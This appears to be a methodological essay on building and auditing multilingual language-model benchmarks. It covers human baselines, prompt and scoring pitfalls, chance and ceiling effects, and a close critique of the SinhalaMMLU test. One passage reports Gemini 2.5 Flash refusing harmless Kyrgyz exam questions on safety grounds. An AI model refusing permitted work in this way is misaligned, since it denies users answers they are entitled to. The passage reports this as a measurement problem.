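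3. Draw 300 items at random, with the same mix of categories as the full test. Give each person 100 of them, so that every item gets four answers. For a subject that needs training, such as medicine, find people who have it.
4. Give people the instructions that the model will get, translated if necessary. Allow no tools, require an answer to every item and record how long each person takes.
5. Offer to read the items aloud to anyone who would rather listen. The reader should not know the key.
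6. Have people mark the answers they are unsure of. Afterwards, before they see any results, let them look those up or ask someone, and record the new answers separately. This second score gives a rough idea of the ceiling.
7. Send every item that all four people missed to someone who knows the subject, starting with those on which the four agreed.
8. Compare the model with people on the same 300 items, and publish each person's score and answers without names.

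If these speakers vary as much as the three Indonesian graduates did, the human average will have a margin of error of about 4 points, which is small enough to tell whether a model scores far above, far below or near the group. The margin grows to about 8 points with five people and about 16 with three. With only three, the builder should publish each person's score separately, use the answers to repair the items and make no claim that a model beats people.

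## Running the models and reading scores near chance or near the top

A model's score on the same test items can change by ten points or more depending on how the builder turns each item into a prompt and marks each reply right or wrong. Both steps can go wrong without producing an error message.

### The language of the instructions

The question has to be in the language being tested, but the instructions around it can be in that language or in English. Romanou and colleagues compared the two on INCLUDE in 2024 and also tried adding a sentence asking the model to consider the region's culture. The table gives accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt.

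| Model (2024) | Native-language instructions | English instructions | Native, with regional sentence | English, with regional sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 76.3% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.6% | 70.7% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.4% | 61.7% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Aya-expanse-32B | 52.4% | 56.6% | 49.7% | 60.0% |

Changing the wording of the instructions shifted the scores of three of the models by about a point at most, but shifted Aya-expanse-32B's score by 10 points. Aya-expanse trailed Qwen by 9 points with plain native-language instructions and by 1 point with the English regional version. These models are two years old, so we can't tell from the table which instruction language suits a current model, and a benchmark builder has to repeat the comparison on the models being tested.

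The right prompt version to publish depends on the claim. A benchmark meant to show what a Yorùbá speaker will get from a chatbot should give its instructions in Yorùbá, because that speaker will write in Yorùbá. English instructions are defensible if the claim is only about what the model knows. Reporting each model's best result out of four wordings is harder to defend, because it favours models whose scores vary more between wordings.

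### Letters, numbers and scripts

Cyrillic option labels make it easy to score a correct answer as wrong. In one KyrgyzMMLU question, the test-taker calculates the fee for sending 600 soms through a post office that charges 10%. The options are 6, 10, 60, 100 and 160. The correct answer, 60, is the third option, so its label is В, the third letter of the Kyrgyz alphabet, which looks exactly like the Latin B. A scoring script that treats the two characters as the same letter will record a correct reply as the second option, 10 soms.

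Turatali and colleagues told models to reply with the option's number instead. In the simplified prompts they publish, the options are numbered from 0 when the prompt includes worked examples, but labelled with Cyrillic letters when it doesn't. Without examples, a reply of "1" could therefore mean the first option or the second. If the real prompts had this mismatch, it didn't stop Llama-3.1-8B from scoring 75% on the Kyrgyz reading test without examples. But the labels would also have changed between the two conditions, and Turatali and colleagues attribute the differences between them to the models' replies alone.

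### Worked examples

Examples show a model what kind of reply to give, and they usually help. When they hurt badly, the first suspect is the set-up. Five examples took Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google, from 70% to 25% on the Kyrgyz reading test. The scores for each kind of text show that something broke:

| Source of the passage | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | 82% | 0% |
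| School mathematics | 50% | 0% |
| News | 71% | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 78% | 100% |
| All 400 items | 70% | 25% |

The model almost certainly wasn't guessing, even though 25% is the score expected from chance, because a model that guesses among four options has less than one chance in a trillion of missing 100 items in a row. The scoring script may have misread the replies. Or the model may have given the same reply every time, which would produce these figures if that option were the correct answer to all the Wikipedia items and to none of the others. Counting how often each option is correct for each kind of text would test the second explanation. Kyrgyz isn't the cause, because the same model fell from 77% to 0% on BoolQ, an English test of yes/no questions about a passage.

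The Kyrgyz version of BoolQ has a less obvious problem. Without examples, seven of the 14 open models scored between 37.9% and 38.6%. With examples, eight scored between 60.1% and 62.8%, and Turatali and colleagues list BoolQ among the tests on which examples clearly helped. But if "yes" is the correct answer to 62.1% of the items, a model that always answers no scores 37.9%, and one that always answers yes scores 62.1%, which is exactly what Gemma-3-4b got with examples. The examples may only have switched most of these small models from one fixed answer to the other. The baseline for this test would then be about 62%, rather than the 50% expected from random guessing. Qwen3-8B rose from 39.2% to 76.9%, so it did learn something from the examples.

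Some of the strongest models scored far below chance on a sample of 100 BoolQ items. GPT-5.1 fell from 88% to 13%, Claude 4.5 Haiku from 87% to 14% and Grok 4.1 Fast from 86% to 16%. Each pair of scores adds up to 101 or 102, close to the 100 expected if the models had answered as well as before but the scoring had reversed yes and no. Reversal can't explain every result, because GPT-5 Mini fell from 86% to 41% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only from 95% to 79%. Reading twenty of GPT-5.1's replies would probably show whether its scoring was reversed.

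### Reasoning before answering

Builders can also let a model write out its reasoning before it picks an option. On INCLUDE in 2024, switching from five examples to reasoning with no examples raised GPT-4o's score from 77.3% to 79.0%, but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 70.6% to 60.6% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 61.4% to 47.3%. Llama and Qwen lost most in the subjects with more mathematics, where reasoning normally helps. This suggests that some replies were cut off at the length limit or that the scoring script failed to find the final answer.

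Romanou and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for a reasoned reply. Tokens are the pieces into which a model splits text, and the same limit allows fewer words in some languages than in others. In *Soro*, a report on a Tajik language model, Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) counted 1.63 tokens per English word and 2.80 per Tajik word for Llama-3.1-8B. At those rates, 1,024 tokens hold about 630 words of English or 370 of Tajik. Anthropic set a limit of 32,768 tokens for Claude Mythos 5, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

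With enough space, reasoning can shrink the apparent gap between languages. Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-ProX*, had a harder version of MMLU translated into 28 languages and ran some models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length first. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the same 11,829 questions:

| Language | Without thinking | With thinking | Gain |
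|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 74.9% | 3.1 |
| Swahili | 46.4% | 56.7% | 10.3 |
| Telugu | 51.0% | 70.3% | 19.3 |

This model scores either 21 or 5 points lower in Telugu than in English, depending on how it is run. Each score should therefore be reported with the reasoning setting and token limit.

### Getting the answer out of the reply

Builders commonly record a model's answer in one of two ways. They run a script that searches the written reply for a label, or they take the label to which the model gives the highest probability as the first token of its reply.

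Comparing the probabilities a model gives to each answer label always yields an answer, so no responses are lost to odd formatting. But the model can't reason first, and any bias towards one label affects the score. Companies that sell access to closed models often return only text, which is why Turatali and colleagues used a script to read the answers of all 26 of their models. They suggest trying probabilities in future versions. They also left out a Kyrgyz translation of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, because the script needed an exact match and couldn't reliably handle the ways Kyrgyz text expresses numbers.

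A score well below chance is a sign of lost answers, as it was on the Kyrgyz HellaSwag and the Luxembourgish exams. MMLU-ProX has ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%, but InternLM3-8B scored 2.2% in Swahili and 1.5% in Nepali, against 40.8% in English. An implausible ranking of languages is another warning sign. GPT-4o scored 59.9% on the English questions and 68.1% on their Marathi translations, though it is very unlikely to understand Marathi better.

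Refusals lower scores too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined some harmless Kyrgyz questions on safety grounds. Without examples it scored 50.0% on KyrgyzMMLU and came 11th of 12 commercial models, although its 85% on the Kyrgyz language questions was the best of all. With examples it scored 65.8% and came second. Refusals may not explain the whole difference, since GPT-5 Mini gained almost as much from the examples. Turatali and colleagues warn readers about the refusals but don't say how many there were.

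A refusal is a failure for the person who asked, so it should count as wrong in the main score. The builder should also publish the refusal rate and the accuracy on the questions the model answered. A model that refuses 20% of the questions and gets 80% of the rest right scores 64%, and a change to the company's filter could quickly raise that score.

### Scores near chance

The builder has to count the options before comparing any score with guessing. The prompts for KyrgyzMMLU mention two to five options. The post office question has five, and a history question on Turatali and colleagues' dataset page has four. If most items are like these, chance is between 20% and 25%. For an equal-category score, the builder averages the chance levels of the subjects.

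The 14 open models scored between 26.0% and 32.1% on KyrgyzMMLU without examples. Corrected for guessing, a score of 28% means that a model knows about 4% of the answers if chance is 25%, and 10% if chance is 20%.

A score above chance may not reflect knowledge. Gemma-3-270m, the smallest of the 14 models, scored 19.3% in chemistry, about what guessing among five options would give. In biology it scored 30.4%, and the other 13 scored between 29.4% and 34.1%. With 1,550 biology items, 30.4% is about five standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, so luck can't explain it. A model that small probably knows very little biology in Kyrgyz. Its score more likely comes from correct answers appearing more often in some positions or tending to be longer than the wrong ones.

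The order of the 14 models near the floor is not very informative. Nine of them scored between 26.0% and 28.6%. When two models guess independently on four-option items, exactly one of them is right on 37.5% of the items (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). At that rate, the smallest detectable difference is 2.4 points, because the equal-category score on KyrgyzMMLU is about as precise as a score from 5,300 evenly spread items. Almost any order among these nine could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-270m finished above the larger Gemma-3-1b. The other five, at 30.3% to 32.1%, are probably slightly better than the nine, but they can't be ranked among themselves.

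Adding worked examples to the prompt revealed some real differences between the models. Qwen3-8B rose to 44.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B rose to about 38%, while most of the others stayed near chance. Improving the prompt separated models of this size more than adding thousands of items would have.

When strong models score at chance as well, the test is the likely problem. On the two-option Kyrgyz WinoGrande, the 12 commercial models scored between 48% and 58% on 100 items, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The same models scored between 83% and 95% on the Kyrgyz reading test. Models that read Kyrgyz that well should score above chance, so the translated items or the scoring need checking before anyone draws conclusions about reasoning in Kyrgyz.

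### Scores near the top

The newest models score close to the maximum on several multilingual tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers Global-MMLU and MILU, a test in ten Indian languages and English. The June card for Claude Mythos 5 also covers INCLUDE.

| Model | Global-MMLU (42 languages) | MILU (11 languages) | INCLUDE (44 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.0% | 89.3% | |
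| Claude Opus 5 | 92.5% | 92.1% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 93.2% | 92.9% | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (September) | 93.6% | 92.9% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.0% | 93.0% | |

Anthropic has since released a successor, as it announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the 0.4-point difference between them on Global-MMLU comes from the safeguards, the settings or chance. Fable 5.1 also leads Fable 5 by 0.4 points. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so there is no good reason to read that lead as progress.

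Faulty items limit how high a model can score. *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimated that 6.49% of the original English MMLU items contain errors. Fable 5.1 misses 6.0% of the items in Global-MMLU, so faulty items could account for nearly all of its misses.

At that level, a model that has memorised a few wrong answer keys can outscore a better one. If 60 of 1,000 keys are wrong, a model that gets 99% of the other items right scores about 93.1%, while a weaker one that gets 97% of them right but has memorised 20 of the wrong keys scores about 93.2%. To learn anything more from such a test, the builder has to read the items that all the strongest models miss, correct or remove the faulty ones, and score every model again.

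A high average can also hide low scores in some languages. A model that scored 95.2% in 37 languages and 85% in five others, which might include Yorùbá, Igbo and Chichewa, would average 94.0% over all 42. Anthropic publishes only the averages for these tests, so its results are poor evidence about any one low-resource language. MMLU-ProX has a separate score for each language. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, one of the strongest models in that study, scored 80.7% in English and 70.8% in Swahili.

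The tests differ in how much room they have left:

- **Global-MMLU and MMMLU** no longer separate the best models. Both inherit MMLU's faulty keys. Global-MMLU still separates the leaders from a model like Sonnet 5, which is 5 points behind Fable 5.1, and it works well for small models.
- **MILU** is nearly as full. The top two Claude models in September were 0.1 points apart.
- **INCLUDE** has a little more room. The best score rose from GPT-4o's 79.0% in 2024 to at least 90.5% in June 2026.
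- **KyrgyzMMLU** separated the commercial models of 2025 clearly, with scores from 48.6% to 66.8% without examples. Newer models have probably narrowed that range. The Wikipedia part of the Kyrgyz reading test was already full, since all 12 models scored between 95% and 100%.

### A pilot before the full run

A full run can be expensive. Romanou and colleagues paid more than $1,000 to run GPT-4o on INCLUDE with five worked examples. The pilot below needs fewer than 3,000 replies and catches most of the faults described above.

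1. Count the options of every item and the position of every key. Work out the chance level, then the score from always choosing the same position and from always choosing the longest option. The highest of these is the score to beat.
2. Set aside 150 items that won't be in the final test, with the same mix of categories. Choose three models: the strongest available, one of the size that matters for the project, and a tiny one that should know almost nothing.
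3. Write 20 control items that give away the answer, such as "The fee is 60 soms. Which option says 60?", in the language of the test. A capable model that misses more than one or two of these has trouble with the format.
4. Run the 150 items and save the complete replies. Sort them into right, wrong, refused, cut off and unreadable. If none of the 150 is unreadable, the true rate is probably below 2%.
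5. Read 30 replies that the script marked wrong and 10 that it marked right for each model, and compare the script's reading with your own. Someone who knows the script of the language should do this, because lookalike letters are easy to miss.
6. Change one thing at a time: English instructions, numbers instead of letters, no worked examples, different examples, and reasoning on or off. On 150 items, a paired comparison will usually reveal only changes of 7 points or more, but broken scoring tends to cause bigger ones.
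7. Look at every category for scores of exactly 0% or 100%, scores well below chance, and scores that don't move when the prompt does. Gemma-3-270m got 20.9% on the English MMLU items, 49.6% on WinoGrande, 0.0% on BoolQ and 25.0% on HellaSwag, both with and without examples. It was almost certainly giving the same reply to every question.
8. If the tiny model beats the score from step 1, look for clues in the items. If the strongest model is at that score, check the keys and the translation. If it is above 90%, the test will probably not separate the best models, and the builder needs harder items.
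9. Fix the prompt, the token limit and the scoring script in writing before the full run, and publish them with the scores and the number of refused and unreadable replies for each model.

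## Judging a finished benchmark: SinhalaMMLU step by step

Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues (2025) built *SinhalaMMLU*, a multiple-choice test of school knowledge in Sinhala, which more than 17 million people in Sri Lanka speak. It has 7,044 questions, and the team tested 26 models on it. They published question counts by subject and school level, and scores by subject group and level, so a reader can check most of their claims with a calculator.

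### What the test contains

Most of the questions come from e-thaksalawa, the education ministry's public e-learning site, which offers past papers and quizzes with answer keys. The rest come from other websites that carry government papers and their marking schemes. The papers are provincial exams for grades 6 to 8 and the national O-Level and A-Level exams, taken at the end of grades 11 and 13. Over two months, four annotators copied questions from scanned papers. The quiz questions came directly from e-thaksalawa.

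Pramodya and colleagues left out grades 1 to 5 because exercises in those grades are mostly drawing and filling blanks. They also left out questions with pictures or sound, and all of mathematics. Sri Lankan maths papers don't use multiple choice, which is a good reason to omit maths. Their other reason, that English benchmarks already cover maths, is weaker because those benchmarks can't show whether a model can follow a maths problem in Sinhala. The test's "STEM" score therefore covers only science.

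The SinhalaMMLU team removed exact duplicates and any question more than 95% similar to another. The answer keys come from official marking schemes, which tend to be reliable. But the team doesn't describe anyone comparing the extracted text with the original pages, and gives no error rate for the scans. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a fourth option for 44 grade 6 to 8 geography questions that had only three. These questions are too few to affect the total, but they make up more than a third of the geography questions at that level.

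The 30 subjects fall into six groups, which the team calls domains:

| Domain | Subjects | Items | Share of the test | Share of items at A-Level | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 13 | 3,419 | 48.5% | 31% | 66.1% | 62.0% |
| Social science | 4 | 1,084 | 15.4% | 26% | 77.5% | 71.3% |
| Other (such as agriculture and home economics) | 5 | 1,038 | 14.7% | 50% | 65.6% | 61.4% |
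| STEM | 4 | 629 | 8.9% | 56% | 61.4% | 60.6% |
| Business studies | 3 | 477 | 6.8% | 50% | 73.1% | 67.5% |
| Sinhala language and literature | 1 | 397 | 5.6% | 30% | 62.4% | 51.3% |
| **All** | **30** | **7,044** | | **37%** | **67.7%** | **62.9%** |

The paper's summary lists 2,585 items for grades 9 to 11 and 2,566 for A-Level. The subject counts add up to the same totals with the two levels swapped, except that one item is missing. This error is harmless, but adding up the columns of a published table takes five minutes and sometimes reveals a worse one.

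### How precise the scores are

Pramodya and colleagues report no uncertainty for any score. Their percentages match whole numbers of right answers if they set aside three questions per subject at each level as worked examples. On that assumption, there were 6,882 scored items, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 4,656 right. By the usual formula, the standard error of its score is 0.56 points and the 95% interval runs from 66.5% to 68.8%. The interval would be somewhat wider if questions from the same exam paper resemble each other.

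Claude leads GPT-4o by 4.7 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, exactly one model would be right on about 45% of the items, and the gap would have a standard error of 0.8 points. The lead is nearly six times that standard error. Claude also leads when the six domains count equally, scoring 67.7% to GPT-4o's 62.4%.

The smallest subject is Biosystems Technology, with 106 items, of which 103 count towards the score. A model that got 65% of them right would have a confidence interval from 56% to 74%. If two models disagreed on a fifth of the items, the smallest detectable difference would be 12 percentage points, which is too large to rank models with similar scores on this subject.

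### Open models and size

Pramodya and colleagues conclude that closed models, such as Claude and GPT-4o, consistently beat open ones and that larger models do better, but the evidence supports only a narrower version of each claim.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are more than 20 points ahead of every open model. The other closed model, Claude 3 Haiku, scored 42.1% against 41.2% for the chat version of Qwen2.5-72B, too small a gap to rank them. The team also tested open and closed models differently. It ran the open models in a compressed 4-bit form and took the option with the highest probability as the answer. For the closed models, a script read the first token of the reply.

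The scores near the bottom are a bigger problem. Guessing on this mix of four- and five-option questions gets about 23%, and 13 of the 26 models scored between 22.1% and 23.4%. Seven of them, from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, got exactly 21.65% (84 out of 388) on the Sinhala language questions. They were probably choosing the same option nearly every time, as some small models seem to have done on the Kyrgyz tests.

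Scores rose with size among the Qwen2.5 base models, from 22.2% at 7 billion parameters to 29.2% at 32 billion and 35.1% at 72 billion. The Llama-3.1 base models showed no such gain, scoring 23.4% at 8 billion parameters and 22.4% at 70 billion. Either these Llama models had almost no ability in Sinhala or something in the set-up hid their ability.

Later evidence gives some reason to suspect the set-up. In *LKValues* (2026), a test of Sri Lankan social values in English and Sinhala, Llama-3.3-70B scored 63.9% in Sinhala and 81.4% in English. On SinhalaMMLU the same model scored 24.6%. Questions about values are very different from exam questions, so the contrast is not conclusive, but checking the set-up by rerunning one large Llama model without compression would take little compute.

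### Whether culture makes the questions hard

The domain scores don't support the paper's most prominent claim about weaknesses, that models struggle in "culturally rich domains such as the Humanities". Claude scored 66.1% in the humanities and 61.4% in STEM, and its humanities score is only 1.5 points below its overall score.

The comparison is misleading, however, because the two domains have different mixes of school levels. More than half of the STEM items are A-Level physics, chemistry and biology, while less than a third of the humanities items are at that level. The published scores by level allow a fairer comparison:

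| Level | Humanities items scored | STEM items scored | Claude, humanities | Claude, STEM | GPT-4o, humanities | GPT-4o, STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 6–8 | 1,162 | 164 | 71.7% | 78.7% | 68.4% | 77.4% |
| Grades 9–11 | 1,128 | 109 | 68.1% | 79.8% | 62.6% | 78.9% |
| Grades 12–13 | 1,051 | 341 | 57.9% | 47.2% | 54.3% | 46.6% |
| **Every item equal** | | | **66.1%** | **61.4%** | **62.0%** | **60.6%** |
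| **Every level equal** | | | **65.9%** | **68.6%** | **61.8%** | **67.7%** |

Weighting the three levels equally reverses the order for both models, putting STEM ahead. The STEM lead is 2.7 points for Claude, which is within sampling error, and 5.9 points for GPT-4o, which is almost three standard errors. The scores support a version of the claim that separates the levels. Up to grade 11, both models score 7 to 16 points lower in the humanities than in science, but at A-Level they score 8 to 11 points higher in the humanities.

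Low humanities scores also don't necessarily show a lack of Sri Lankan knowledge. Catholicism, Christianity and Islam account for 29% of the humanities items, and much of their content isn't specific to Sri Lanka. Pramodya and colleagues found that models did best in fact-based subjects such as these.

Pramodya and colleagues have better evidence in a set of 1,608 questions that they hand-picked because they require knowledge of Sinhala vocabulary, literature or local culture. One question asks what the threshing-floor term *aluhan wadima* means, with options that include tying oxen together and drawing a ritual design in ashes. Claude scored 39.4% on this set and GPT-4o 39.1%. The paper compares these scores with each model's score on the whole test, which includes the cultural questions. The drop is even larger when compared with the remaining questions, on which Claude scored about 76%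 and GPT-4o about 70%. School level can't explain the drop, because Claude's lowest score in any domain at any level is 45.7%.

So these questions are much harder for the models, but it is less clear that missing cultural knowledge is the reason. The paper doesn't state how many people chose the questions, how often they agreed, or whether they had seen the models' answers first. Readers also can't rule out faulty or debatable answer keys.

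GPT-4o correctly answered 241 questions that Claude got wrong. That count almost certainly covers only the cultural set, because if it covered the whole test, GPT-4o would have scored far below chance on the questions Claude missed. Claude missed 974 cultural questions, so GPT-4o got about 25% of those right, roughly what guessing would produce. Both models missed the other 733. A Sri Lankan teacher could estimate how many of these have a wrong answer key by reading 50 of them. If nearly all the keys were correct, the claim about culture would be well supported.

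### The other claims

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| A-Level questions are hard because of their content, and not only because they have five options | After the team deleted one wrong option at random, Claude rose from 60.1% to 66.1%, still below its 70.4% on grades 9–11 | Supported, though the subjects differ between levels |
| Questions that ask for a false or wrong statement are harder, except for GPT-4o | Claude scored 58.4% and GPT-4o 59.6% on about 245 such items | Supported for Claude, which lost 9 points. Open for GPT-4o, whose loss of 3 points is about one standard error |
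| Worked examples barely help open models | Three examples moved Qwen2.5-72B from 35.1% to 35.2% | Open, for the reason below |
| Translated questions read less naturally than native ones | Two Sinhala speakers rated 100 native science questions at 97.3 out of 100, and 100 from the Sinhala Global-MMLU at 71.1 | Supported for that translation's wording. There is no evidence on whether the wording changes models' scores |
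| Most open models have limited readiness for real exams | Most barely reach the usual 40% pass mark | Open, since multiple choice earns only 40–50% of the marks in these exams |

Qwen2.5-72B's overall score stayed steady with three worked examples because large changes at different levels averaged out. Its score rose 8 points on grades 6 to 8 and 6 points on A-Level, but fell 12 points on grades 9 to 11, to 25.5%. It makes little sense for examples to help with the easiest and hardest questions but hurt performance on those in between, so the most likely cause of the drop is a fault in the grades 9 to 11 run.

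### What the team did well, and the limits they state

SinhalaMMLU's greatest strength is its material, which comes from the curriculum that Sri Lankan pupils follow. No subject has fewer than 100 scored items. The instructions are in Sinhala, and the team tested them with and without the subject name. The paper reports counts and scores by level, so a reader can find the faults above from the paper alone.

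Pramodya and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Exam papers with marking schemes were hard to get, so the humanities and social sciences have too many items. They didn't let models reason before answering. They also didn't test people, because each subject would need pupils of the right age and training, ideally around exam time. They cite national pass rates instead, but warn that these aren't directly comparable with the models' scores.

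SinhalaMMLU reports no check for contamination, although the questions and answer keys were on public websites and mostly date from 2012 to 2023. The missing check matters more each year, as companies train new models on fresh copies of the web. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

Exam questions are in formal Sinhala, but much everyday writing is less formal. In Cohere Labs Community's *Sinhala Is Not Just Low-Resource*, the engineer Sayuru Bopitiya says that many people type Sinhala in Latin letters and mix in English, as in "ada weather eka kohomada?" to ask about today's weather. Rajapakse and Weerasinghe (2026) measured how well 24 open models predict Sinhala text, and the typical model's error measure was more than 300 times as high for Sinhala in Latin letters as for Sinhala script. A good SinhalaMMLU score is therefore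 weak evidence that a chatbot will handle Sinhala text messages well.

### What a benchmark report must contain

Checking SinhalaMMLU required its item sources, item counts by category, and scores by domain and level. Some checks could not be completed because the paper does not report agreement between annotators, uncertainty estimates, a description of the people who took the test, or each model's answer to each item. Three recent publications set out what reports should include, but none was written for low-resource languages.

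*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. As mentioned earlier, only 16% of the benchmark papers reported any statistics. The review also found that 32.4% compared models with a human baseline and 53.4% gave evidence that the test measures what it should. These figures are approximate, because the reviewers' agreement on 46 papers they coded twice was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Like most of these benchmarks, SinhalaMMLU has neither error bars nor a human baseline. Based on the review, the paper makes eight recommendations, with checklists, on matters from sampling to contamination.

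*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for how AI companies report tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. A grader gives each criterion a full point, half a point or nothing. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the report describes it completely. The criteria about threats don't apply to a school exam, but most of the others do. The rule that information counts only if it is in the report itself also applies, and it saves readers from searching earlier papers.

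Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built software that gathers published results and flags missing information. Of 50,461 results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the run, usually the token limit or the temperature. The typical benchmark had about a tenth of the documentation they look for. SinhalaMMLU would probably get the same flag. Its paper gives a temperature for GPT-4o but not for Claude, though this omission does little harm for one-token answers.

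| What a reader needs | SinhalaMMLU | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item sources | Yes | How the makers set and checked the grading criteria | How the makers developed the items | Sampling method and any reused data |
| Counts by category | Yes, by subject and level | Total number of items | A separate place for each category's score | Total number, with sub-skills measured separately |
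| Category weights | Not stated, but recoverable | No | Not named | No |
| Agreement | No | Yes, between human graders | Checks on the scoring | Variation between raters |
| Uncertainty | No | Yes, with the number of runs | Not part of its automatic checks | Yes, with a reason for the sample size |
| People tested | None, with a reason | How the makers found them and what they scored, or why there were none | Baselines | Background of any human raters |
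| Prompts and settings | Prompt, but only some settings | Exact model version, settings and prompting | Temperature and token limit | Effect of the answer format, and checks on the scoring script |
| Result for each item | No | One example item with a response | Possible through a linked database | No |

A later Sinhala test shows why STREAM's criterion on the exact model version matters. *Sinhala Physical Common Sense Reasoning Dataset for Global PIQA* (2026) reports a score of 64.5% for GPT-5 in its conclusion, but its list of limitations mentions a single run of GPT-5 mini, so readers can't tell which model got the score.

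The three sets of requirements barely cover category weights and per-item results, which matter a great deal for a test with 30 uneven subjects. A paper can state its weights in one sentence. Per-item results need a spreadsheet with a row for each question, giving its subject, level and correct answer, and a column for each model's answer. For SinhalaMMLU that would be 6,882 rows and 26 columns. Anyone with that file could compare two models item by item, see which models always chose the same option, and find every question that all the strong models missed. The project's code repository, naist-nlp's *SinhalaMMLU*, contains the evaluation code and scripts but lists no such file.

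Pramodya and colleagues released SinhalaMMLU under a licence that forbids sharing modified versions. A teacher who found 40 wrong answer keys could report them but couldn't publish a corrected test without permission. Because Sinhala has so few tests, a licence that lets other people publish corrections would be more useful.
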